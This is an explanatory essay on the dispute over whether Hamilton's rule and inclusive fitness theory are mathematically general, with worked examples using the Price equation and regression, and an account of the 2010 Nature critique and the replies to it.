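# The dispute over whether inclusive fitness theory is mathematically general, and its lessons for alignment theory

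## What do kin selection, Hamilton's rule and inclusive fitness mean?

Inclusive fitness theory is the part of evolutionary biology that deals with natural selection on social behaviour, especially behaviour that leaves an animal with fewer offspring but helps others have more. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton set it out in two papers in 1964. Its best-known result, Hamilton's rule, is a condition under which altruism between relatives spreads. Biologists have since applied the theory to subjects as different as ant colonies and the virulence of parasites. Since the 1970s they have also argued about whether its mathematics holds for all natural selection or only under special assumptions. Researchers in alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, have similar disagreements about what certain theorems show about real systems.

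### The puzzle

Natural selection spreads traits that help their bearers leave offspring. Sterile worker ants leave none, so they cannot pass on their own features, yet their instincts and bodies often differ greatly from those of the fertile ants around them. In the *Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin wrote that sterile insects had at first seemed to him "actually fatal to my whole theory". He resolved the problem by treating the colony as the unit of selection. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson recount in *The evolution of eusociality* (2010) that he compared the sterile worker to a well-flavoured vegetable and the queen to the plant that produced it.

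Workers are the extreme case, but there are others. A bird that gives an alarm call draws the predator's attention to itself. Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, adds the example of an insect that tastes bad. The taste can deter a predator only after the predator has bitten the insect, which may be too late to save it. *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (Frank, 2013) quotes an explanation that the geneticist R. A. Fisher gave in 1930. Caterpillars that live in groups are probably siblings, so a predator that has learned to avoid the taste spares the victim's brothers and sisters. Fisher valued this protection at half that of protecting the victim itself, and noted that a whole brood might benefit. He did not develop the idea into a general theory.

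### Hamilton's answer

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, started from the familiar case of parental care. A gene for parental care can spread because each offspring has an even chance of carrying any given gene of the parent. Offspring matter here only because they are close relatives. A full sibling has the same chance of sharing the gene, so a gene that makes its bearer help siblings can spread for the same reason.

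In its modern form the condition is

rb > c

where c is the cost to the actor, b the benefit to the recipient (both in offspring) and r the relatedness between them. Hamilton's own version was a ratio: the gain to the relative, divided by the loss to the altruist, must exceed 1/r.

Suppose that if a bird helps its full sister raise her brood, it has one fewer offspring of its own (c = 1) and the sister raises three more (b = 3). For full siblings r = 1/2, so rb = 1.5, which is greater than c, and a gene for helping spreads. Counting copies of the gene shows why. Suppose the gene is rare and the helper has one copy. The offspring it gives up would have inherited that copy with probability 1/2, so the loss is half a copy. The sister has the gene with probability 1/2 and would pass it to each of her three extra young with probability 1/2, so the gain is 3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or three quarters of a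 copy. If the help had produced only one and a half extra young on average, the gain would have been three eighths of a copy, and the gene would have declined. To break even, the help must produce two extra young for each offspring given up if the recipient is a full sibling, four if it is a half-sibling and eight if it is a first cousin.

A sterile worker has no offspring. A gene that makes her sterile can still spread if her work adds enough siblings to the colony, because some of those siblings become queens or males that carry the gene without expressing it.

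If a gene is common, strangers share it too, but helping a random stranger does not raise its frequency. Hamilton therefore split every benefit into two parts. A fraction r, the relatedness, goes to copies of the actor's genes that the recipient has inherited from a common ancestor. The rest, 1 − r, goes to genes in the same proportions as they already occur in the population. He called this second part the diluting effect and showed that it changes the speed of evolution but never its direction.

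In 1964 Hamilton calculated r from pedigrees. By 1970, as Frank describes, he had moved to a statistical definition, r = Cov(p,q)/Var(p), where p is how much of the gene the actor carries and q is how much its partner carries. Under this definition, r is how much more likely than chance a partner is to carry the same gene. This correlation usually comes from family ties, but it can have other sources. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), Hamilton had already imagined a gene complex that gives its bearers a visible feature, lets them perceive it in others and makes them respond to it. Biologists later nicknamed this a "green beard".

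### A process, a condition and a quantity

People who write about this subject often run three ideas together. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, separates them as follows.

Kin selection is a process of natural selection in which relatedness between interacting individuals affects which traits spread. It occurs whether or not anyone has a good theory of it.

Hamilton's rule is a condition, rb > c, for a trait to increase under selection. It concerns a population.

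Hamilton defined an individual organism's inclusive fitness as the number of its own offspring, minus those it has because of others' help, plus the additional offspring others have because of its help, weighted by its relatedness to those others.

Most of the dispute concerns Hamilton's rule and the quantity called inclusive fitness. Both sides accept that kin selection occurs and that relatedness matters. Biologists have found altruism directed at relatives in microbes, insects and vertebrates, as Birch and Okasha note in *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (2015). Biologists also disagree about how much relatedness contributed to the origin of insect colonies, but Birch does not think this is the core of the controversy. The arguments support his view, since showing that inclusive fitness is badly defined for some class of animals would not refute the rule, and showing that the rule fails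 would give no reason to doubt that animals help their kin.

### Counting the same offspring twice over

Hamilton described inclusive fitness as the number of adult offspring an animal actually produces, after that number has been "first stripped and then augmented". Stripping removes whatever is due to the animal's neighbours, harms as well as benefits. Augmenting adds the animal's own effects on its neighbours' offspring, each multiplied by its relatedness to that neighbour.

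Hamilton called the number before stripping "neighbour-modulated fitness". It is an individual's actual number of offspring, including the effects of its neighbours' behaviour. Birch and Okasha compare the two measures using an animal with three social partners. Each partner gives it a benefit b, and it gives each of them b in return, at a total cost of c. Its neighbour-modulated fitness is a baseline, plus the 3b it received, minus c. Its inclusive fitness is the baseline, minus c, plus r times the 3b it gave.

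The two figures will usually differ for any single animal, but they should give the same comparison between animals with the gene and animals without it. This is easy to check with a small invented population.

Suppose 200 animals live in 100 pairs. They reproduce by cloning, and each would have four offspring without help. Forty carry a gene for helping, which gives the helper one fewer offspring and its partner three more. There are 12 pairs of two helpers, 16 mixed pairs, and 72 pairs with no helper. Of the 40 helpers, 24 (60%) have a helper as partner, compared with 16 (10%) of the 160 non-helpers. The difference, 0.5, is the relatedness in this population, and the formula Cov(p,q)/Var(p) gives the same value.

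We can now credit each offspring to the parent that produced it. A helper has 4 − 1 + 3 = 6 offspring if its partner helps and 3 if not, and the average over all 40 helpers is 4.8. A non-helper has 7 if its partner helps and 4 if not, and the average over all non-helpers is 4.3. Helpers therefore average 0.5 more offspring than non-helpers, and their share of the population rises from 20% to just under 22%.

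Help produces 120 extra offspring, 72 born to helpers and 48 to non-helpers. The inclusive method subtracts all 120 from their parents' totals and credits them to the 40 animals whose help produced them, at half value because r = 1/2. Each helper then scores 4 − 1 + 1.5 = 4.5 and each non-helper scores 4, so helpers are again ahead by 0.5, which equals rb − c.

If the results agree, the choice between the methods is largely a matter of convenience. Hamilton preferred the inclusive count because his formula for neighbour-modulated fitness was unwieldy, requiring a more detailed description of each relationship than r alone. According to Birch and Okasha, modellers have since come to prefer the neighbour-modulated method, which they tend to find simpler. It is also slightly more general, since it does not require them to trace each social trait to a single controlling genotype. The advantage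 of the inclusive count is that it contains only effects the actor controls, so a biologist can ask which behaviour would increase it, much as one might ask what a decision-maker ought to do.

### Additivity, synergy and weak selection

The inclusive count depended on the example's assumption that each helper added exactly three offspring to its partner, whatever the partner did. This made it possible to say who was responsible for which offspring. The general assumption that each action adds a fixed amount to fitness, whatever others do, is called additivity.

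Synergy is a departure from additivity in which an action's effect depends on what the partner does. Two people can carry a sofa upstairs that neither could move alone, so the result can't be divided into separate contributions from each person. Nowak and colleagues point out that many tasks in an insect colony need several workers at once. Synergy can also be negative. In an example from Birch, a bird that calls has already given away its position to nearby predators, so it gains less from its neighbours' calls than a silent bird would.

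Negative synergy can make the rule fail in the invented population. Suppose two helpers in the same pair get in each other's way, so that each has four offspring instead of six. The average for helpers drops from 4.8 to 3.6, while non-helpers stay at 4.3, so the gene for helping declines. But r is still 1/2, and a lone helper still gives up one offspring so that its partner can have three more. Anyone who puts those figures into rb > c will wrongly predict that the gene spreads.

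Weak selection is the assumption that the trait differences under study change fitness only slightly. It can justify additivity as an approximation, even where large differences in behaviour would interact strongly. Small effects nearly add up because the interaction between them is a small number multiplied by another small number. For example, two successive price rises of 1% raise a price by 2.01%, which is close to the 2% found by adding them, but two rises of 50% raise it by 125%, not 100%. Birch applies this reasoning to the alarm call. Suppose most birds call with probability q and a mutant calls with probability q + δ, where δ is tiny. The mutant's extra calling changes its own fitness and its neighbours' by amounts proportional to δ. The interaction between its extra calling and a neighbour's is proportional to δ², which is small enough to ignore.

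Hamilton's 1964 derivation used additivity and weak selection, and it left out synergy. Additivity enters in his first equation, where an individual's fitness is one basic unit, plus the effect of its own genotype, plus the sum of its neighbours' effects on it. In a section on the model's artificialities, Hamilton explained that the size of an effect therefore cannot depend on the recipient's genotype or its state at the time. He found this assumption reasonable for animals that give things away but much less so for animals that compete, since the contestants' strength tends to determine how the prize is divided.

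Hamilton needed weak selection for a different reason from Birch's. Relatedness calculated from a pedigree is accurate for genes that are not under selection, but selection makes it less accurate. Hamilton expected a good approximation when selection was slow, hoped for "some guidance" when it was not, and admitted that he had failed to work out the size of the error. He also assumed random mating and non-overlapping generations, and he excluded new mutations.

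In the second paper Hamilton nevertheless proposed that animals in general will seem to value their neighbours' fitness against their own according to how closely they are related. He called the statement "unrigorous" and thought that perhaps nobody should feel entirely confident of it until someone had worked out a more comprehensive argument, so the question of how far the result extends dates back to Hamilton himself.

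### Two opposite verdicts

Biologists have since disagreed sharply about how generally Hamilton's rule holds. Nowak and colleagues wrote in a heading that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds". Defenders of inclusive fitness theory call it "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself", a phrase Birch quotes. In reply to the 2010 paper, the biologist Andy Gardner and his colleagues wrote that it was simply incorrect to say the rule needs restrictive assumptions.

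Birch and Okasha argue that both statements are correct because they are about different versions of the rule. Nowak and colleagues treat b and c as fixed effects of the behaviour, like the three offspring given and the one lost in the example above. This payoff version fails when there is synergy. Gardner and colleagues treat b and c as regression coefficients, which are averages computed from the whole population as it stands, using a derivation that starts from an identity called the Price equation. This regression version gives the right answer even for the helpers who get in each other's way, because the calculation of b and c already includes the damage they do to each other.

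## How does the Price equation make Hamilton's rule true in every case?

The regression version of Hamilton's rule combines the Price equation, which expresses the change in a gene's frequency as a covariance, with regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data. Queller (1992), in *A general model for kin selection*, combined them in the form that defenders of the rule later adopted. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and does not assume that the effects of behaviour add up. A small population with synergy shows how this is possible.

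### Cooperation that spreads only when it is common

Suppose that animals live in pairs and reproduce by cloning, as in the earlier example. An animal's gene score p is 1 if it has a gene for cooperating and 0 if it does not, and q is its partner's score. Its fitness w, the number of offspring it has, is

w = 2 − p + q + pq

Each animal has two offspring before any effects of cooperation. Cooperating reduces an animal's own offspring by one (c = 1) and increases its partner's by one (b = 1). If both cooperate, synergy gives each one more (d = 1). A cooperator has three offspring if its partner cooperates and one if not, while a non-cooperator has three if its partner cooperates and two if not. Relatedness is 1/4.

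Under the payoff version of the rule, cooperation should never spread, because rb is 1/4 and c is 1. That prediction holds when half the animals cooperate. Of 16 pairs, five then have two cooperators, six have one and five have none. Ten of the 16 cooperators have a cooperating partner, and the 16 together have 36 offspring. Only six of the 16 non-cooperators have a cooperating partner, but the 16 together have 38 offspring. The cooperators' share therefore falls from 50% to 48.6%.

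When 80% of the animals cooperate, the payoff version gives the wrong answer. Among 25 pairs there are now 17 with two cooperators, six mixed pairs and two with none. The 40 cooperators average 2.7 offspring and the ten non-cooperators 2.6, so the cooperators' share rises to 80.6%. Cooperators do better here because they more often have a cooperating partner and gain the extra offspring from synergy. The two averages are equal when 2/3 of the animals cooperate. Cooperation spreads above that frequency and declines below it, even though b, c, d and r stay the same.

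### The Price equation

Price (1970), then at University College London, published a formula for the change in a gene's frequency from one generation to the next. It uses covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. To find the covariance of fitness and gene score, take each animal's fitness minus the average fitness, multiply it by the animal's gene score minus the average score, and average the results over the population. The covariance is positive if animals with the gene tend to have more offspring than animals without it, and negative if they tend to have fewer. Multiplying out the brackets gives a shorter recipe:

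Cov(w,p) = average of wp − (average of w × average of p)

Let f be the gene's frequency, which is the average of p, and let W be the average fitness. Assume for the moment that offspring have exactly the same score as their parent. The gene's new frequency is then the average of wp divided by W, because each parent counts in proportion to its number of offspring. Subtracting the old frequency f and multiplying by W gives

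W × Δf = average of wp − (W × f) = Cov(w,p)

where Δf is the change in frequency. In the population with 50% cooperators, the average of wp is 36/32 and W is 74/32. The covariance is therefore 1.125 − 1.156, or about −0.031. Dividing by W gives −0.0135, which is the fall from 50% to 48.6%.

Offspring do not always match their parents. Let t be the average score of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own score. The same steps then give the full Price equation:

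W × Δf = Cov(w,p) + average of wt

The covariance is the part of the change due to selection. The average of wt is the transmission term, which covers everything that makes offspring differ from their parents.

This derivation is not specific to genes. Price gave the example of students taking a course. If their chances of passing vary with IQ, and the course does not change anyone's IQ, the covariance gives the difference in average IQ between the students who start and those who pass. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, describes the equation as an exact rewriting of total change, which must hold for any two populations whose members can be matched as ancestors and descendants. The equation does not explain why some individuals have more offspring than others. Price thought that writing selection as a covariance had no advantage for numerical calculation but "much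 advantage for evolutionary reasoning".

He also explained the covariance using a graph of each individual's fitness against its gene score. The best-fitting straight line has slope Cov(w,p)/Var(p), where Var(p), the variance, is the covariance of p with itself and measures how much p varies. The change due to selection is exactly proportional to this slope, even if the line fits the individual points badly, as it may when fitness does not follow a straight line. When scores are 0 or 1, the slope is the cooperators' average fitness minus the non-cooperators', which is −0.125 in the population with 50% cooperators and +0.1 in the one with 80%.

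It was through this equation, according to Frank, that Hamilton arrived at the statistical definition of relatedness, r = Cov(p,q)/Var(p).

### From the Price equation to Hamilton's rule

The slope mixes two influences. An animal's own gene affects its fitness, and so does its partner's gene, which matters here because cooperators have cooperating partners more often than non-cooperators do. Queller's method separates the two by regressing fitness on both scores. In the version that Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, work through, fitness is

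w = a − Cp + Bq + e

Here a is a constant and e is the residual, an animal's actual fitness minus the fitness that the rest of the formula gives it. Capital letters distinguish the regression coefficients B and C from the fixed payoffs b and c. B is how much higher fitness tends to be for animals whose partners have the gene, after allowing for the animals' own scores. C is how much lower fitness tends to be for animals that have the gene themselves, after allowing for their partners' scores.

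The method of least squares chooses a, B and C to make the average of e² as small as possible, which forces the covariance between e and p to be zero. Suppose the covariance were positive, so that animals with the gene tended to do better than the formula predicts. Reducing C by a small amount h, and adjusting a to match, would change the average of e² by −2h Cov(e,p) + h² Var(p). If h is small enough, the first term outweighs the second and the error falls, so the original C was not the best choice. If the covariance were negative, a slightly larger C would likewise fit better. Queller (2017) notes in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution* that a residual is always uncorrelated with a variable that the regression used as a predictor.

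The formula for fitness can now replace w in Cov(w,p). The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, and a constant has no covariance with anything, so

Cov(w,p) = −C Var(p) + B Cov(p,q) + Cov(e,p)

Cov(e,p) is zero, and Cov(p,q) equals r Var(p) by the definition of relatedness. If the transmission term is also zero, the Price equation becomes

W × Δf = (rB − C) × Var(p)

W is positive if there are any offspring, and Var(p) is positive if some animals have the gene and others do not. The gene's frequency therefore rises exactly when rB > C.

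In the example, two comparisons are enough to find B and C. Cooperators average 0.125 fewer offspring than non-cooperators, and animals with cooperating partners average 1.375 more than animals without them. The fitted formula must reproduce both differences:

rB − C = −0.125

B − rC = 1.375

With r = 1/4, the solution is B = 1.5 and C = 0.5. The formula does not fit any animal perfectly. The ten cooperators with cooperating partners each have 0.1875 more offspring than it predicts, and the six other cooperators each have 0.3125 fewer. Ten times 0.1875 equals six times 0.3125, so the errors cancel among the cooperators, and they also cancel among the non-cooperators.

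The calculation shows why the rule cannot fail. The first of the two equations sets rB − C, the rule's left-hand side, equal to the actual difference in fitness between animals with the gene and animals without it. Least squares therefore always gives values of B and C that reproduce this difference, whatever pattern of fitnesses produced it.

So far B has measured what an animal receives, which is the neighbour-modulated way of counting. B can also measure what an animal gives, meaning the extra offspring its partner has if the animal itself carries the gene. Okasha and Martens point out that the two coefficients are equal. This is easy to see in a population of pairs, because every animal is also its partner's partner. The same B therefore works for the inclusive count.

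### Costs and benefits that change with frequency

If 80% of the animals cooperate, the same method gives B = 1.68 and C = 0.32. Then rB is 0.42, which is greater than C, and cooperation spreads. At 50%, rB was 0.375, which is less than the C of 0.5. The regression version is right both times. B and C have changed even though the behaviour has not. A cooperator still gives up one offspring, gives its partner one, and gains one more if the partner cooperates too.

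| Share of animals that cooperate | B | C | rB | What happens to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.32 | 0.68 | 0.33 | Declines |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 | Declines |
| 2/3 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | No change |
| 80% | 1.68 | 0.32 | 0.42 | Spreads |
| 95% | 1.77 | 0.23 | 0.44 | Spreads |

B and C change because the regression formula has no term for pq. The extra offspring from synergy have to go somewhere, and the fit divides them equally between an animal's own gene, where they reduce the cost, and its partner's gene, where they increase the benefit. Gardner, West and Barton (2007), in *The Relation between Multilocus Population Genetics and Social Evolution Theory*, give the general result for games of this kind:

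B = b + kd and C = c − kd, where k = [r + (1 − r)f] / (1 + r)

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a cooperator's partner also cooperates. It rises from 0.625 when half the animals cooperate to 0.85 when 80% do, so k rises from 0.5 to 0.68. Without synergy, d is zero, so B equals b and C equals c at every frequency, and the regression version is the same as the payoff version.

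Positive synergy makes 2/3 a tipping point in the example. A population that starts just above it moves towards universal cooperation, and one that starts just below it loses cooperation altogether. Negative synergy can instead keep both types in the population, because cooperating is then most advantageous when few others do it.

### What the proof requires

The proof makes no assumption about how behaviour affects fitness, but it requires the transmission term, t, to be zero. In a population of clones without mutation, t is always zero because every offspring has its parent's score. In sexual reproduction, t can differ from zero. A parent with one copy of a gene and one copy of an alternative has a score of 1/2, but each of its eggs or sperm carries either the gene or the alternative. Grafen (2006) explains in *Optimization of inclusive fitness* that if each copy has an equal chance of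 being passed on, the expected value of t is zero for every parent, however many offspring it has.

Some genes break this condition by getting into more than half of the eggs or sperm of a parent with one copy. If such a parent passes the gene to 60% of its offspring, t is 0.1 for that parent, and the gene can spread even when rB is less than C. Mutation can also make the transmission term differ from zero. So can chance, because a parent with few offspring may pass on one copy more often than the other, though Price expected such effects to average out. The regression version is therefore always right about the direction of selection, but it is right about the total change in the gene's frequency only when selection alone is changing it.

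The predictors must also be gene scores. Biologists usually observe behaviour, and a regression of fitness on behaviour can leave a residual that is correlated with the gene. Suppose a gene for helping also protects its bearer against disease. Animals with the gene will do better than their helping alone would predict, so Cov(e,p) will not be zero and the proof fails. According to Queller, such calculations must also assume that the behaviour accounts for the whole relationship between the gene and fitness. Regression on the genes themselves removes the need for that assumption, and in his 1992 abstract Queller credits the generality of the rule to a "genic perspective".

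If partners always have the same score, no data can separate the effect of an animal's own gene from the effect of its partner's, so B and C have no unique values. This exception is harmless because r = 1 in that case, and Hamilton's rule then depends only on B − C, which does have a unique value.

The result covers one generation at a time. To follow the gene further, a biologist needs the next generation's values of r, B and C, which the Price equation does not supply. In the example, they are easy to find because the payoffs and the pattern of pairing are known. Gardner and colleagues argue that whether a biologist can project forward depends on the model they apply the equation to. Frank similarly argues that any two equivalent ways of writing the total change can be projected equally far into the future if they start from the same assumptions.

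### Three versions of the rule

Birch and Okasha distinguish the payoff, weak-selection and regression versions by what the cost and benefit stand for.

| Version | Meaning of cost and benefit | Main assumptions | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | Fixed effects of the behaviour | Effects on fitness add up | An exact condition that the same b and c satisfy at any frequency |
| Weak-selection | Rates at which fitness changes with small changes in behaviour | Small differences in the trait; gene effects that add up | An approximate condition that tolerates synergy |
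| Regression | Averages over the current population | None about how behaviour affects fitness | An exact condition for the current generation, with B and C that may change in the next |

Most theorists use the weak-selection version, according to Birch and Okasha. It suits traits that vary by degrees. In the example, suppose all the animals cooperate with the same probability z, except for a few mutants that cooperate with a slightly higher probability, z + δ. Each extra act of cooperation costs a mutant one offspring, but with probability z its partner also cooperates and the mutant gains one back through synergy. The net cost is therefore 1 − z for each unit of extra cooperation. By the same reasoning, the benefit to the partner is 1 + z. With r = 1/4, selection favours slightly more cooperation if (1 + z)/4 > 1 − z, which is true when z is above 0.6.

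This threshold differs from 2/3 because the earlier calculation compared animals that always cooperate with animals that never do, whereas this one compares animals that behave almost alike. If both partners are mutants, their extra cooperation also produces synergy of its own, but, as with the alarm calls, the amount is proportional to δ² and small enough to ignore.

The approximation works because the animals behave similarly. Suppose instead that they either always or never cooperate, as before, but that b, c and d are all a hundred times smaller. Selection is again weak, but the synergy is still as large as the cost and the tipping point is still 2/3. Okasha and Martens specify that the approximate rule relies on the kind of weak selection in which the competing strategies are alike.

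The weak-selection version also assumes that gene effects add up, meaning that two copies of a gene have twice the effect of one and that other genes do not alter the effect. This is different from assuming that payoffs add up. The regression version doesn't need gene effects to add up either.

### The case for full generality

Gardner and colleagues call Hamilton's rule "an exact and general statement of social evolutionary change". They start from the algebra above, which divides selection on a gene exactly into two parts for any pattern of fitnesses. The direct part, −C, comes through the bearer's own genes, and the indirect part, rB, comes through the bearer's association with partners who carry the same gene. Synergy changes the size of these parts but does not add a third.

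On this view, the counterexamples misidentify b and c. Gardner, West and Wild (2011), in *The genetical theory of kin selection*, say the confusion arose because researchers took the parameters of particular models to be the b and c of Hamilton's rule. Queller (1985), in *Kinship, reciprocity and synergism in the evolution of social behaviour*, had argued that synergy makes the rule fail, and added a coefficient to correct it. Gardner, West and Barton report that Grafen replied the same year that this coefficient disappears if b and c are defined as average effects on fitness. They accept that Queller's condition is correct and find it useful because it keeps the components of fitness separate, but they call rb > c with fixed payoffs a "naive statement" of the rule.

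Geneticists were using averages of this kind long before the dispute, which is one good reply to the worry that the defenders have rescued the rule by redefining its terms. The effect of replacing one copy of a gene with another often depends on which other copy the individual has, so R. A. Fisher fitted a straight line and took its slope as the average effect of the replacement. Okasha and Martens show that this problem has the same form as the synergy game, with the two copies in one individual corresponding to the two animals in a pair. In *What is inclusive fitness theory, and what is it for?*, Marshall (2016) argues that anyone who rejects the statistical approach to social behaviour should presumably also reject quantitative genetics, which has used it with great success.

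The other reply is that the regression coefficients follow from what Hamilton meant. Rousset (2015), in *Regression, least squares, and the general version of inclusive fitness*, derives them directly from the verbal interpretation that led to the idea of inclusive fitness. Marshall sees this as linking the regression version to Hamilton's original talk of average effects on fitness. The historical claim is only partly convincing, because both sides can find their version of the rule in Hamilton's work. His 1970 paper did use the Price equation, and Gardner and colleagues cite it when they say that the payoff version is not his rule. But his additive model of 1964 used neither the Price equation nor regression, as van Veelen (2025) points out in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*.

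Generality also lets us see that apparently different processes have the same structure. Gardner and colleagues compare kin selection with genetic hitchhiking, in which a harmful gene spreads because it tends to occur in the same individuals as a beneficial one. A gene for altruism harms its bearer, but the bearer's partners tend to carry copies of it, and those copies benefit the bearer. The same mathematics describes both processes, though the associated genes are in the same individual in hitchhiking and in different individuals in kin selection.

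The associated genes can even belong to different species. Gardner and colleagues model pairs with one partner from each of two species. Pairs of cooperators produce more new pairs than other pairs, so cooperators of one species come to be associated with cooperators of the other. In mixed pairs, the non-cooperator gains and its partner loses. When cooperation is rare, the condition for its spread again takes the form rB > C, with r now measuring an association between species. More intense conflict within mixed pairs harms cooperators but also strengthens the association between them. It changes r, B and C, but in this simple model the changes cancel exactly, so the condition for cooperation to spread stays the same.

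Marshall adds that biologists need to divide selection into parts to explain why a trait evolved. Otherwise, they can conclude from a mathematical model only that selection favoured the trait. Separating the direct and indirect parts lets them distinguish altruism from behaviour that benefits both parties. This argument is weaker than the algebra, because the parts of an exact division need not correspond to separate causes. Okasha and Martens, for example, accept the regression version as mathematics but question whether B and C measure the causal effects of cooperation.

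The proof also does not cover all of inclusive fitness theory. Grafen used the Price equation in 2006 to argue for the stronger claim that selection tends to produce organisms that act as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness. His model allows a wide range of genetic systems, but it assumes additivity and does not let fitness depend on how common a behaviour is. He called these "important limitations" and wrote that nobody had yet settled how to define inclusive fitness without additivity. The regression version gives a condition for a gene to spread in such cases, but it does not show that the animals carrying the gene are maximising anything.

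Defenders of the general rule do not recommend it for solving every problem. Gardner, West and Wild distinguish general kin selection theory from the simplified methods biologists use for particular questions, and Marshall similarly separates concepts from tools. Gardner, West and Barton warn that the general rule "hides a lot of detail" and that using it naively can lead to mistakes. They find it easier to use ordinary population genetics or game theory to work out when a trait will spread, and then use Hamilton's rule to interpret the answer.

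## What did the 2010 attack claim, and what did the evidence on insects decide?

*Nature* published the attack by Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson in August 2010, 18 years after the regression version of Hamilton's rule appeared in print. The attack drew attention partly because of its third author, E. O. Wilson, an authority on ants. Wilson had once been a main proponent of Hamilton's explanation of sterile workers, as Woodford (2019) recalls in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, but by 2010 he had changed his mind. He told the science writer Carl Zimmer (2010) that the theory "was getting tattered".

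Wilson's doubts began with an idea about sex determination. In ants, bees and wasps, females develop from fertilised eggs and males from unfertilised ones. A male therefore has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to every daughter. Full sisters share everything they get from their father and, on average, half of what they get from their mother, so their relatedness is 3/4. A female's relatedness to her own daughter is only 1/2. Many biologists took this to explain why eusociality, in which some members of a colony give up reproduction to raise the young of others, had evolved so often in this group. According to Nowak and colleagues, the idea failed because termites had never fitted it and biologists then found eusocial beetles, shrimps and mole rats with ordinary sex determination.

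The arithmetic was less favourable than it looked, because a worker's relatedness to her brothers is only 1/4, so her average sibling is no closer to her than her own offspring would be. Defenders of inclusive fitness had already accepted that this system of sex determination might matter little, so the failure of the explanation based on it did not decide the larger dispute.

### The mathematical argument

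The mathematics, in a long supplement to the paper, compares two strategies, A and B, in a population of fixed size. Offspring usually copy their parent but occasionally mutate to a random strategy, so neither strategy disappears for good. Selection favours A if A's share of the population, averaged over a very long time, is more than half. When mutation is rare, this is true if and only if selection increases A's share on average over all the states the population passes through. The derivation assumes a constant total birth rate, but not additivity or weak selection.

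Nowak and colleagues then worked out the further assumptions needed to turn this condition into a statement about inclusive fitness. Selection must be weak, and interactions must take place in pairs and have effects that add up. The pattern of interaction must either stay fixed or be very simple, meaning that any two animals either interact or don't, and every animal competes equally with every other to reproduce. If all this holds, the two methods give the same answer. Nowak and colleagues asked why anyone would use a method that works in a few cases when another works in all of them.

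One of their examples is a task that succeeds only if three animals all cooperate. Each animal that cooperates loses c, and if all three cooperate, each also receives b. If one refuses, the other two each lose c and get nothing. As with the two people carrying a sofa, nobody can divide the result into the separate contributions that Hamilton's definition requires.

A second example tests Hamilton's rule where additivity holds. Animals live in a ring. A cooperator gives up c for each of its two neighbours, and each neighbour receives b. Now and then a randomly chosen animal dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the gap with an offspring. Offspring settle next to their parents, so neighbours are closely related. In a ring of 100, the relatedness between neighbours is about 0.94. The payoff version therefore predicts that cooperation will spread if b is more than 1.06 times c, but b actually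 has to be more than 2.04 times c.

The payoff version goes wrong because it ignores competition. Help makes a neighbour more likely to win a vacant place, but the loser is the animal three places from the helper, which is also a relative. The cost of helping has a similar side effect, since it gives an advantage to the animals two places away that compete with the helper. A full inclusive fitness calculation includes all of these effects. Writing r₁, r₂ and r₃ for relatedness at one, two and three places, selection favours cooperation if

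−c + (b/2)r₁ + c r₂ − (b/2)r₃ > 0

With values of 0.94, 0.88 and 0.83, this gives the correct threshold, allowing for rounding. Inclusive fitness therefore works in the ring, although rb > c fails when b and c are the payoffs. Nowak and colleagues accept this, and wrote that their criticism of the rule was not aimed at theorists who call the whole sum "Hamilton's rule".

The ring also supports their warning about measuring relatedness without a model. Suppose animals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and each new offspring replaces a random neighbour. Relatedness is the same as before, but cooperation never evolves.

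Their contrast between a general theory and a special one is less convincing. They call their accounting a generalisation of Price's method, and no one can use it to draw conclusions about a particular species without supplying a model of births and deaths. The defenders' claim of generality rests on the same kind of mathematical identity.

### The 2011 letters

In March 2011, *Nature* printed five critical letters and a reply. One of the letters, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot, Abe and colleagues, 2011), had 137 signatories and denied that the theory needs weak selection, additivity, pairwise interaction or a special population structure. It argued that Nowak and colleagues had confused a general theory with models of specific cases, in which researchers make simplifying assumptions to get equations they can solve. As support, it cited Hamilton's 1970 paper, Queller's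 1992 paper and the work of Gardner and colleagues, which are sources of the regression version of the theory.

*Nowak et al. reply* (2011) confirmed that the two sides were discussing different rules. In it, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson wrote that the rule almost never holds "if cost and benefit are parameters of individual actions", which describes the payoff version. They knew that others had defined the two terms more generally, and cited Queller, but they objected that such costs and benefits depend on the entire system, including population structure, and so have no explanatory power.

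The two mathematical claims are therefore compatible, as Birch and Okasha argue. The remaining dispute was over whether numbers that change with the population should be called the cost and benefit of a behaviour.

The critics had a better case against treating inclusive fitness as a quantity that belongs to an individual. Abbot and colleagues replied that the theory "simply partitions natural selection into its direct and indirect components". But that partition divides selection on a gene, and it does not show how many offspring to attribute to each of three animals that succeed only together.

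One of the other four letters, by Herre and Wcislo, was about halictid bees, a family with both solitary and social species. Nowak and colleagues had emphasised insects that feed their larvae as they grow, whereas these bees stock each cell with food in advance. Nowak and colleagues thanked Herre and Wcislo for pointing out the slip but said that it did not affect their argument.

The three authors also made a more important clarification, about relatedness. Their 2010 supplement had stated that "relatedness does not drive the evolution of eusociality". In the reply, they wrote, "We do not argue that relatedness is unimportant."

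### Sex ratios and policing

Abbot and colleagues also defended the theory by listing 16 areas of research in which it had been useful, from alarm calls to the virulence of parasites. Their main example was the ratio of males to females.

When brothers compete with one another for mates, a mother gains little from having more sons, and selection favours producing more daughters. Biologists can test this prediction by counting males and females. According to Abbot and colleagues, the theory has explained up to 96% of the variation in sex ratios in comparisons across species and 66% within species, while studies in ecology and evolution explain an average of 5.4% of the variation in what they measure. The comparison is generous because it sets one field's best results against the average across all fields of ecology and evolution, but very few theories in biology predict anything this closely.

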